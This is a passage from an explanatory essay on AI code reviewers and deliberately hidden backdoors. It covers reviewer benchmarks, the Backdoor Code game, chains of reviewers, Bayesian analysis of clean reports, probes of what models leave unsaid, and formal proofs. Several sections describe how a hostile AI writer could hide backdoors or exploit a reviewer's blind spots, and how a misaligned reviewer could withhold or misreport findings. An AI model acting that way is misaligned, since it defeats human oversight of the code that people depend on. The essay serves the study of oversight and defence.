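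OpenAI hired experienced engineers to rate the comments, and they found it difficult. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that it is very hard to tell whether a comment is correct when the code isn't yours and you don't maintain it. Even on familiar code, Trębacz had several times dismissed a comment, only to find after an hour's work that it was right.

### When a comment is worth making

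Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision. They reasoned that developers bypass a defence that is slow or noisy, and then it catches nothing. They want the reviewer to make comments for which this sum is large:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Say that catching a real bug now saves the team 120 minutes, checking a comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20, for example because somebody "repairs" code that was sound. A comment with a 60% chance of being correct is then worth

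0.6 × 120 − 15 − 0.4 × 20 = 49 minutes.

With a 15% chance, it is worth

0.15 × 120 − 15 − 0.85 × 20 = −14 minutes,

so the reviewer should leave it out. The break-even point is a 25% chance. The simpler threshold in the section on training ignored the damage that a false alarm does beyond the time spent checking it, and would have put the break-even point at 12.5%.

The threshold depends heavily on the kind of flaw (all times are in minutes and purely illustrative):

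| Possible flaw | Saved if real | Checking | Lost to a false alarm | Worth reporting above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in an internal tool | 5 | 2 | 20 | 88% |
| Ordinary bug | 120 | 15 | 20 | 25% |
| Bug that is hard to confirm | 120 | 60 | 20 | 57% |
| Backdoor | 60,000 | 60 | 20 | 0.13% |

The third row uses the hour that Trębacz spent on a single comment. When a comment takes that long, even one with a 60% chance of being correct is worth only 4 minutes. The last row assumes that a backdoor would take up a thousand hours of the team's time. A reviewer looking for backdoors should therefore report suspicions that are almost certainly wrong, which is the opposite of what developers usually want from it. OpenAI lets developers adjust how readily its reviewer reports suspicions, using written instructions for all or part of a project. For example, a bank could ask for every faint suspicion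 about the code that moves money, and only for near-certain bugs elsewhere.

OpenAI also keeps this reviewer separate from the automatic checks it uses to train models to write code. Those checks can tolerate many false alarms, and they can use information about the task that a reviewer of everyday code has to guess. Trębacz and colleagues warned that using one reviewer for both jobs could spoil both, because a writer trained to pass its review might pick up overcautious or stilted habits that frustrate people. This warning applies directly to the original proposal, in which the same reports reward the reviewer and can penalise the writer.

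### What a review costs next to the code

Trębacz and colleagues tested how little effort a review needs compared with writing the code. They started with bugs that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. They then gave a newer reviewer different budgets of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which largely determine its running cost) and counted how many of those bugs it found. With a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious bugs.

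Recall was lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people at every budget, and it fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. The savings are therefore smallest on model-written code, which is the kind the proposal is about.

This experiment can't show how many bugs the reviewer misses, because the test set contains only bugs that a similar reviewer had already found. Suppose a project has 100 bugs, of which the earlier reviewer found 40. If the newer one finds 36 of those, it scores 90%, but it could have found anywhere from 36% to 96% of all the bugs, depending on how many of the other 60 it caught. Trębacz and colleagues also pointed out that if a larger budget leads to new findings, the test can't show whether they are correct until a person checks them.

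In daily use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer is similarly effective on both, even though the writer and the reviewer use the same underlying model and could miss the same bugs. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because authors can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one, and the percentages don't account for bugs the reviewer misses.

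Trębacz and colleagues called over-reliance a serious risk because teams could treat a clean report as a guarantee of safety. In the talk, Trębacz said OpenAI was already starting to see people rely on the reviewer this way. The company has also seen fewer merged changes that later need a bug fix, but it gave no figures.

### The Backdoor Code game

OpenAI's figures are about ordinary bugs, which nobody tried to hide. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the skills of hiding and finding backdoors grow as models become more capable in general. One of their experiments was a game called Backdoor Code:

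1. The writer receives a competition-level programming problem with a correct solution in Python. It thinks of five possible backdoors, builds the most promising one into the solution and names an input that triggers it.
2. Automatic checks test whether the altered program still passes the problem's hidden tests and gives a wrong answer on the trigger. If it fails either check, the writer tries again, up to five attempts in total.
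3. The reviewer reads the program, without comments, and judges whether it contains a backdoor. It does this five times, and the majority verdict counts.

The writer wins if its backdoor works and the reviewer doesn't flag it. The reviewer wins in all other cases, including when the writer never produced a working backdoor.

Engels and colleagues had 14 models play both roles against one another. They then gave each model two Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess, with one rating for reviewing and one for writing. If the reviewer has rating *R* and the writer has rating *W*, the reviewer's chance of winning is

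1 / (1 + 10^((*W* − *R*)/400)).

If the ratings are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning. A reviewer 200 points ahead wins 76% of the time, and one 400 points ahead wins 91%. Engels and colleagues measured general capability with the same kind of rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

Reviewers started with an advantage. Even the strongest writers won only about half of their games against the weakest reviewers. But as general capability rose, writers' ratings climbed steeply while reviewers' ratings barely moved. If both trends continued, writers would eventually overtake reviewers.

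The climb is steeper because more capable writers produced working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better, which makes it less alarming. Reviewers were no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a more capable model had written it. Suppose reviewers miss half of all working backdoors. A writer that produces a working backdoor in 40% of games then wins 20% of games. If it improves to 80%, it wins 40% and its rating rises, although it is no better at deception. It can't win more than 50% unless it learns to hide its backdoors better.

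The game is also much simpler than a real attack. The programs are short, while real attacks can spread across several files. Engels and colleagues noted that the backdoors are often obvious to people, because they only have to get past automatic tests. The game doesn't measure precision, so a reviewer that flagged every program would win every time. The experiments date from early 2025, and the highest-rated model tested was GPT-4o. Newer, much stronger models may well hide backdoors better.

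### Chains of reviewers

Developers may one day need to oversee a writer that is more capable than any reviewer they trust. One idea, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, is to work up to that writer in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted reviewer for a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the most capable model. Every check has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding a step makes each check easier but adds another chance to fail.

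A chain of reviewers can make good use of an advantage that reviewers already have over writers, but it can't create one. Suppose reviewers have a 400-point lead in the game over writers of equal general capability, and each point of general capability adds one point to both game ratings. If the most capable writer is 400 points above the trusted reviewer in general capability, that gap cancels the lead, and a direct check succeeds 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each reviewer is 200 points ahead of the writer it checks and succeeds 76% of the time, so both checks succeed 58% of the time. A second model in between lowers this slightly, to 56%. If reviewers have no initial lead, a direct check succeeds only 9% of the time, and adding one model in between reduces that to 6%.

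Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to the ratings from their games. With a gap of 400 points in general capability, the best chain succeeded 10.0% of the time in Backdoor Code, compared with 51.7% for debate before a weaker judge. A judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, so the higher figure doesn't show that debate works well.

The 10.0% is probably too pessimistic for the game itself, because a reviewer that flipped a coin would catch half of the backdoors in a single round. The figure is also extrapolated from an experiment whose most and least capable models were only 274 points apart, and the calculation assumes that writers' ratings keep rising in a straight line. But if writers gain only by producing working backdoors more often, the rise must stop once nearly all their backdoors work. For real software, the figure could be too high or too low, since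 larger programs have better places to hide a backdoor, but reviewers can use tools that the game doesn't provide.

### How many known bugs reviewers find

Several tests from 2026 use bugs from real projects. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried to trace each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified to the pull request that introduced it. The reviewer gets that pull request and has to catch the bug before it enters the project. The researchers excluded bugs that a model judged impossible to recognise from the code and bugs they couldn't trace to a single pull request, which left 174.

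The two best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, each found about a third of all the bugs, and 46% and 49% of the most severe ones. Every model found more bugs when it criticised and revised its own review before submitting it. These models are weaker than the best of late 2026, but they may have seen some of the fixes in training because the bugs come from public projects.

By contrast, Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, wrote comments that other models judged useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that asked only whether the comments were helpful would be pleased with the reviewer and not know how much it missed. OpenAI reports that more than 80% of reactions to its own reviewer's comments are positive, but that figure also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

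Pereira and colleagues also checked how reliable the judging models were. On 60 comments, one judging model agreed with the majority of three expert developers 72% of the time. Pairs of experts agreed with each other on between 48% and 75% of the comments. Small differences between reviewers on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

Tests can measure an AI reviewer's skill without relying on a judge's opinion. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned problems that human reviewers raised into tests. A coding agent revised each pull request using only an AI reviewer's comments, and the reviewer succeeded if the revised code passed. Together, four review tools, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, solved only about 40% of the tasks.

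A failed task doesn't always mean the reviewer missed the problem, though. In one example, a human reviewer objected to a 200-character limit on a database field and asked for a field without a limit. Claude Code raised the same objection but suggested a higher limit, so the revised code failed the test.

Precision varies even more than recall. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared its own tool with Claude Code, running each with several models. Its tool found 12% to 20% of the known problems, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched one. Claude Code found more problems with two of the models, 23% to 29%, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched. Using the figures for an ordinary bug in the table above, a comment needs a 25% chance of being correct to be worth reading, so the average comment from Claude Code would waste time. The true precision of both tools is probably higher, because the benchmark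 counts a comment about a real problem as wrong if that problem isn't on its list.

### Backdoors in larger programs

None of these bugs was deliberate. The closest evidence on backdoors in programs of realistic size comes from compiled programs. Compiling turns source code into instructions for a processor and discards most of the names and structure that make code readable. People usually run software in this compiled form, which can contain things that the public source code lacks, as in the XZ Utils attack.

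For *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in open-source network programs. They gave AI agents the compiled programs and tools for analysing them, but no source code. In most tasks, the agent had to name the exact function that contained the backdoor. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time, although a skilled human analyst could have spotted these backdoors relatively easily. Models also reported problems in clean programs 28% of the time. In one task, Opus 4.6 examined the right function, assumed that its suspicious behaviour was legitimate and never returned to it. If a model then reported such a program as clean, someone reading only the report would not know that it had noticed anything suspicious.

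Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a table of later results from the same benchmark, shows some progress on false alarms. A version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors without flagging any clean programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% but flagged 17% of the clean ones. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so flagging no clean programs is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. Grabowski and colleagues want a rate below 0.001% for practical use, because nearly all software is clean. If one program in 10,000 had a backdoor, a tool with Gemini's results would flag about 1,700 clean programs and have about a 49% chance of finding the backdoor.

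The table doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026. Newer studies include some of them but measure how well models understand compiled programs, which is only part of finding a backdoor. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) reports that three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, understood two small programs about as well as skilled human analysts and worked far faster. Larger programs quickly filled a model's context window.

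*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tested agents on tasks averaging about 17,000 lines of source code. Agents that were good at finding security flaws in source code weren't necessarily good at analysing compiled programs. Removing the names left in a compiled program hurt their performance considerably, while compiler optimisations, a classic obstacle for human analysts, hardly affected it. This suggests that the agents relied more on names than on what the instructions did. If reviewers of source code do the same, a hostile writer could easily mislead them through its choice of names.

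An older technique did much better on a narrower task. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that uses fuzzing instead of an AI model. Lily fuzzes the new version of a program for ten minutes and records the kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. It raises an alarm if an input causes a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't make on the same input.

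On average, Lily caught 90% of changes and 83% of releases that contained a backdoor. It raised false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases. It also supplies the input that set off the alarm, so a person can run it to check. However, the test included only 13 changes with backdoors, and the method works only if the backdoor makes the program do something unusual. The backdoor in `may_withdraw` only changes an answer from False to True. The bank's software would then make the same requests as for any approved withdrawal, so Lily would probably miss the backdoor. A reviewer that reads the code could still find the extra branch, so it makes sense to use both.

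### When code outpaces human review

An AI reviewer that misses most bugs does less harm if people still read the code carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened to human review at a mid-sized software company, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal after ten months, by which time it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

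Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

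These shares can mislead because the total number of pull requests tripled. For every 100 in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number that received a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that received no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and the company's other rough indicators of quality didn't get noticeably worse. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but cautioned that such indicators miss many defects and incidents. A backdoor that nobody has triggered would not show up in them. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on AI spending, so other companies may have changed less.

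Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research projects on GitHub and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests that showed signs of AI use than of other pull requests. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines than before, whether or not the pull requests showed signs of AI use. They may have been paying less attention, but they may also have had less to say about code that an AI reviewer had already commented on.

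Developers disagree about whether to resist this trend. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck limiting the gains from AI, and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has taken the first position to its limit by instructing its agents that people must not review code. Pereira and colleagues instead recommended using AI reviewers to assist people, not to decide which changes to merge, because the best systems in their benchmark found only a third of known bugs. But the company that He and colleagues studied had begun, late in the study period, to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, bypassing human reviewers.

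## What it shows when a reviewer reports nothing

A company that merges code after AI review alone relies on clean reports, because it merges the changes in which the reviewer found nothing. A person can check a reported flaw with a witness, such as an input that triggers it, whatever the reviewer's track record. But trust in a clean report has to rest on the reviewer's recall, which is the share of existing flaws it finds.

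### How much a clean report lowers the risk

Suppose that 1% of programs contain a backdoor and that the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 programs, 100 have a backdoor and 9,900 don't. The reviewer passes 9,405 of the sound programs. If its recall is 80%, it also passes 20 of the backdoored ones, so about 0.2% of the programs it passes have a backdoor. If its recall on deliberate backdoors is only 10%, it passes 90 of them, and the share rises to about 0.95%. A program that passes review is then almost as likely to have a backdoor as one that was never reviewed.

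Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, covers the general case. Let *π* be the share of programs with a backdoor, *r* the recall and *f* the share of sound programs that the reviewer wrongly flags. After a clean report, the probability of a backdoor is

*π*(1 − *r*) / (*π*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability of a backdoor divided by the probability of none. A clean report multiplies the odds by (1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*):

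| Reviewer | Recall | False alarms | Odds multiplied by | A 1% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at finding backdoors | 80% | 5% | 0.21 | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on compiled programs | 49% | 17% | 0.61 | 0.62% |
| Poor at finding backdoors | 10% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95% |
| Flags programs at random | 5% | 5% | 1 | 1% |

The second row uses the benchmark results from the previous section. The multiplier doesn't depend on how common backdoors are, which helps because nobody knows how common they are.

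A report of no findings is also weaker evidence that the code is safe if training has taught the reviewer to withhold findings it is unsure of. With the penalty of 4 from the section on training, a reviewer that is 75% sure of a backdoor would report nothing. Developers can avoid this by asking for a probability as well as a list of findings. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers, concedes that a model may silently approve a change it is unsure about, whereas a human reviewer would usually mention the doubt.

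Its main remedy is to have several agents, possibly running on different models, review each change and to require that they agree. If two reviewers each have 80% recall and their mistakes are unrelated, two clean reports lower the 1% risk to about 0.045%. But if the second reviewer makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the risk stays at 0.21%, where it was after one clean report. Two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case, though their mistakes are unlikely to match exactly.

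### Estimating recall with planted flaws

Software testers have long planted flaws to estimate how many real ones they are missing. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method, known as error seeding, in the early 1970s. Biologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of the marked fish turns up in a later catch.

Suppose a tester plants 50 flaws in a program. The reviewer finds 40 of them, along with 12 real flaws that nobody planted. Its recall on the planted flaws is 80%. If the real flaws are equally easy to find, those 12 are also about 80% of the total, so the program has about

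12 × 50 / 40 = 15

real flaws, and 3 remain. The estimate is rough. With only 50 planted flaws, the reviewer's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, which would leave between about 1.5 and 6 real flaws. Luck in which real flaws the reviewer found widens the range further.

The formula isn't much help with a clean report. If the reviewer finds 40 planted flaws and no real ones, the estimate is zero real flaws, which seems far too confident. A more useful figure is the chance that the reviewer missed every real flaw. If it catches 80% of flaws and its misses are independent, it would miss a single real flaw 20% of the time, both of two flaws 4% of the time and all of three 0.8% of the time. A clean report is therefore good evidence that a program isn't full of bugs. But an attacker needs only one backdoor, and a clean report is much weaker evidence that the program doesn't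 contain one.

The estimate that 3 flaws remain assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. For the older bug detectors described in the section on training, recall fell by more than half when researchers replaced planted bugs with real ones. If recall on real flaws is 40% instead of 80%, the 12 discoveries imply 30 real flaws, of which 18 remain.

Tests with planted flaws can also underestimate a reviewer if those flaws are harder to find than natural ones, as OpenAI's were. But CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues found that its lead over ChatGPT was larger on those than on natural ones. For an accurate estimate, testers should therefore plant flaws that differ from those in the reviewer's training.

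With backdoors, the assumption fails for a more basic reason. A hostile writer, unlike one who makes a mistake, puts the flaw where it expects the reviewer to miss it. Suppose a reviewer finds 95% of flaws in ordinary code but only 10% of those in the scripts that build the program. A tester who plants 45 flaws in the code and 5 in the scripts will measure a recall of about 87%. An attacker who knows the reviewer's habits will use the scripts, where the reviewer finds only 10% of flaws.

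Testers can better estimate the relevant number by having someone try to fool the reviewer. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee et al., 2026) reports that three AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of the flaws that AI attackers had deliberately hidden in open-source code, and fewer in the harder settings. These rates are far better than the 10% in the example above, but they apply only to attackers like those in the test, and only if those attackers tried their best.

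Saunders and colleagues ran an early version of this test with text summaries. They asked people to write summaries with a flaw that was hard to detect. Other people found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with a model's critiques, so they missed more than half of the flaws even with the model's help.

### Measuring what a model leaves unsaid

A reviewer may fail to report a flaw because it didn't notice anything wrong, or because it noticed something and didn't say so. A more capable reviewer would help with the first problem, but the second requires better ways to get the model to say what it knows. Saunders and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing how well a model writes answers, tells good answers from bad ones, and explains what is wrong with the bad ones.

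These abilities have no common unit, so the researchers measured each by the quality of the answers it led to:

1. For generating, the model writes an answer, and the researchers record the average quality.
2. For discriminating, the model writes two answers to the same question and gives a probability that each one is flawed. The researchers keep the answer with the lower probability.
3. For critiquing, the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the problem is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious problem.

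On the artificial tasks, a program that knew the right answers took the person's place.

Suppose a model writes a sound version of `may_withdraw` half of the time, so its generating score is 50%. If it writes two versions, both are sound in 25% of pairs, and exactly one is sound in 50%. If choosing by the model's probabilities gives the sound version in 80% of those mixed pairs, its discriminating score is 25% + 0.8 × 50% = 65%. If choosing by its critiques gives the sound version in only 60% of mixed pairs, its critiquing score is 55%, and the discriminator-critique gap is 10 percentage points. A perfect judge would score 75%, because both versions are flawed in the remaining 25% of pairs.

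In the experiments, discriminating and critiquing both led to better answers than generating alone, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. Discriminating worked better than critiquing on summaries and on 3-SAT, the logic puzzle from the section on complexity theory, but worse on adding six-digit numbers and on multiple-choice questions about a text.

The gap did not change consistently with size across the five models. It stayed about the same on summaries and may have shrunk with size on most of the artificial tasks, but it grew on the multiple-choice questions. Saunders and colleagues, whose tasks did not involve code, concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques.

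A model can be better at explaining flaws than at detecting them because somebody checks its critiques. If it isn't sure which digit of a sum is wrong, it can name one, and the check shows whether the guess was right. Nobody corrects its probabilities in the same way. A code reviewer has the same advantage, because it can test a guess by running the program.

A gap in the other direction doesn't prove that a model is holding something back. Saunders and colleagues suggested that a discriminator might recognise the style of someone who often writes flawed summaries, and mark a summary down without having found a flaw in it. A code reviewer could similarly learn that messy functions tend to contain bugs. It would have a useful suspicion but no specific bug to report. Showing people eight critiques instead of one narrowed the gap on summaries but didn't seem to close it.

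Leike, who had worked on these experiments, was more optimistic in a later essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He called the gap surprisingly small, and wrote that his team had since struggled to find a clean example of it in toy tasks or in a code dataset they had made for the purpose. He argued that if models often hid what they knew, this should be easier to demonstrate. He still found it worrying that the gap didn't shrink as models grew. Without figures for the code dataset, it is hard to tell whether the models named nearly every flaw they detected or detected few flaws at all.

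### Newer measurements on code

Later studies have mostly looked for the gap with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes code. Researchers train the probe on examples of vulnerable and safe code, then compare its classifications with the model's answers.

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports a large difference for three versions of the coding model Qwen:

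| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy of the model's answer | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51% | 69% |
| 7 billion | 49% | 79% |
| 14 billion | 40% | 82% |

The difference grows from 18 to 42 points. Part of it may reflect what the probe learned from its labelled training examples, and the model could answer only yes or no. The increase would be alarming if it measured what the model knew but did not report.

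*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) used a stricter test. Wiryadi trained probes for five open models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, on four types of vulnerability in Python, then tested them on functions from before and after the repair of 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. The probes rated the vulnerable version as riskier in 61% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

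The models' written answers were much less informative. In 72% to 97% of pairs, they gave the same verdict on both versions, which doesn't identify the vulnerable one. Wiryadi recovered some of the missing information without a probe by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" before it answered. With the best prompt for each model, this ranked 45% to 58% of pairs correctly. The probes did better for all five models, but their lead over step-by-step prompting was statistically significant for only one. These models therefore seem to register slightly more than they report, but they are far weaker than the best reviewers of late 2026.

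Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, tested ten models on 114 real vulnerabilities and their repairs, and compared each verdict with its explanation. About 30% of the correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but identified the wrong line as the cause and described the faulty line as good practice. A developer who followed the report would have changed correct code and left the bug in place.

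Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable functions but identified the right cause in fewer than 10%. This difference isn't enough to show a wide discriminator-critique gap, because a correct verdict can be a lucky guess. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable would get the same result even if it couldn't recognize the bugs.

The same caution applies to the most recent models. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 64 pairs of functions from before and after a repair. In every bug, the program used memory after releasing it. The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, but the models named the right type of flaw in only 3% to 16% of cases. Because the verdicts were barely better than chance, most of the gap between those figures probably comes from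 luck. The models also saw only extracts of each program and couldn't run anything, unlike the reviewers that companies use.

A model may notice a bug while reasoning and still report nothing. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes cases in which a model correctly identified a vulnerability or its fix in its reasoning, then contradicted itself in the final verdict. Developers who keep only the verdict lose this information. They could have a second model read the reasoning behind each clean report and look for suspicions that the first one dropped.

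### Would a copy of the writer give it away?

Leike's argument from copies, which he made in his interview with Filan, links the gap to backdoors. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A model that plants a backdoor knows that the backdoor is there.
2. Another copy of the model, or a similar one, would recognise it.
3. Training the copy as a discriminator, to separate flawed code from sound code, would bring this knowledge out.
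4. If the discriminator-critique gap is small, the copy would also mention the backdoor when asked for a critique. Its silence would therefore be reassuring.

The first step is reasonable when a model plans a backdoor and writes it in one go. It is weaker when a model has picked up a bad habit. If training rewarded code with a certain security hole, the model may keep writing such code without representing the hole as a flaw, and every copy of the model would then miss the same hole in review. *The End of Code Review* raises this possibility for models of the same family, which may fail to flag the kinds of vulnerability they tend to write.

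The second step doesn't account for the different information available to the two copies. The reviewer has the writer's skills but no memory of where the backdoor is (see the first section). It also lacks any secret the writer used, such as the payment reference that produces a stored hash.

There is some evidence that models struggle to judge their own finished code. *Critique-Coder* had its trained model write ten solutions to each programming problem, then judge every solution 64 times. Choosing the solution with the most approvals didn't improve the results. The paper notes that this fits earlier findings that models can't reliably evaluate their final answers without the reasoning that led to them or some outside information. The model had only 4 billion parameters. Its mistakes were also unintentional, so the result is evidence about the copy's skill at judging code, not its willingness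 to report problems.

Being a copy of the reviewer can even help the writer, since it can use its own judgement to predict the reviewer's. Suppose the reviewer would catch nine out of ten of the writer's backdoors, and the writer can predict perfectly which ones. If the writer considers 20 unrelated ideas, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one that the reviewer would miss. Real predictions would be less accurate, but 90% recall on typical backdoors is still weak evidence that the reviewer would catch the one such a writer would choose.

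Leike supported the third step with a rough calculation. Suppose one neuron (a single unit in the model's network) held the information that the code was bad. Each labelled example would rule out about half of the remaining candidates, so about 30 examples would be enough to find it among a billion neurons. Leike stressed that models don't work this way. He argued more broadly that discriminator training can adjust all the weights at once, so it should be able to use any relevant knowledge anywhere in the model's activity.

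OpenAI's own later experiment counts against this. As the section on training described, CriticGPT-style reviewers still named the planted bug about 54% of the time in the cases where the best discriminator was most confidently wrong. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that discriminator training was not enough to extract what the model knows, and left closing the gap to future work. One likely reason is that writing a critique lets a model reason step by step, while the discriminator only outputs a score. If the copy reads past the backdoor without noticing it, a discriminator also can't extract the writer's knowledge of it from the copy.

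In the fourth step, a small gap is reassuring only if the discriminator also detects most of the backdoors. Suppose one reviewer detects 90% of backdoors and reports 60%, while another detects 12% and reports 10%. The second reviewer's gap is 2 points instead of 30, but it leaves 90% of backdoors unreported, compared with 40% for the first. A small gap shows only that a reviewer reports most of what the discriminator can detect. Developers can measure the discriminator's detection rate only on backdoors they already know about. Even if that rate is high, a reviewer that reports planted flaws in a test might deliberately stay silent about a real one.

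Leike's argument works best for finding problems. A large gap is a clear warning that the reviewer isn't reporting what it can detect. A complete record of the writer's drafts and reasoning would strengthen the second step.

### Replacing silence with a proof

In the same essay, Leike doubted that reviewing code is easier than writing it when reviewers can't run it first because they fear it could escape its test environment. He thought it might then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. Another option is to require positive evidence that the code is sound.

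A reviewer can supply some of this evidence by recording its reasoning in a form that software can check. Hu and colleagues built VERA, a tool that has the model list each piece of memory a program reserves, uses and releases, along with the memory's state at each step. VERA then compares the list with the source code, mostly using fixed rules. It exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that an AI judge missed when reading ordinary prose. A clean report with such a record at least shows what the reviewer looked at. But the check covers only the reviewer's reasoning, so passing it doesn't prove that the program is sound.

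A machine-checked proof establishes that a program always meets its specification. Someone writes the specification in a formal language, and a person or model writes the proof. A small, well-tested program called a proof checker then verifies every step. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, because a wrong step makes the check fail.

For `may_withdraw`, the specification could require that for every balance *b*, amount *a* and payment reference *r*,

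may_withdraw(*b*, *a*, *r*) is True exactly when 0 < *a* ≤ *b*.

In the version with a backdoor that opens for one 64-bit reference, a proof has to cover both branches of the code. On the ordinary branch, the function returns whether 0 < *a* ≤ *b*, so the proof is immediate. On the backdoor branch, it always returns True, so the proof would have to show that every amount is positive and within the balance. That is false for an amount of 50 and a balance of 0, so the proof fails without anyone having to try all 18 billion billion possible references.

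This works even when the code stores only the hash of the secret reference. A proof would have to show that no reference produces the stored hash, but the secret one does, so no valid proof can exist, even though only the writer can open the backdoor. Requiring a proof therefore keeps out this kind of backdoor, which blind testing couldn't do, as long as the developers reject any program that comes without one. They will also reject some sound programs, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that the code is wrong.

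Proof languages also let authors mark a step as assumed without proving it, which is useful for unfinished work. A model under pressure to produce a proof could assume the hard part. Developers therefore have to check that the finished proof contains only assumptions they have approved.

The difficulty is now in getting the specification right. Suppose the bank requires only that the function never approve an amount larger than the balance. A function that always returns False meets this requirement, and so does one that approves a withdrawal of minus 50. The Underhanded C Contest's image program and Dual_EC_DRBG would also have passed under poor specifications.

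The specification may also leave out whole kinds of behaviour. If it describes only a function's return values, it may not rule out code that also sends customer data to another computer or reveals a secret through how long it takes to run. The proof also relies on the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware working as assumed.

A person can usually read a specification much faster than the program, and planted flaws can help test whether the specification is complete. A tester can take a correct version of `may_withdraw`, change it in 50 harmful ways and count how many of the faulty versions the specification rejects. Each one it accepts shows that the specification is missing something. If it accepts a version that approves a withdrawal of minus 50, for example, a person can see at once which rule to add.

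The labor required has long kept proofs out of ordinary software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel that researchers verified in 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. AI models could greatly reduce this labor. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the author usually has to supply more of the proof.

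Models did worse when they also had to write the specification. In *VERINA*, by Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), the best general-purpose model wrote a correct and complete specification for only about half of the 189 programming tasks, and in a single attempt it proved fewer than 5% of its programs correct. Both benchmarks are at least about a year old, so current models would probably do better. But their tasks are mostly short, self-contained programs, while a bank's software also includes databases, web pages and other companies' code that nobody has formally specified. The bank could reasonably demand a proof for `may_withdraw`, but it would still depend on clean reports for most of the software around it.

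## Trusting a reviewer that may be misaligned

A reviewer that reports no bugs or backdoors may lack the skill to find them. But a misaligned reviewer could also withhold what it finds, or file misleading reports.

### Four ways to mislead

| What the reviewer does | Does running a witness expose it? | Does a second review expose it? |
|---|---|---|
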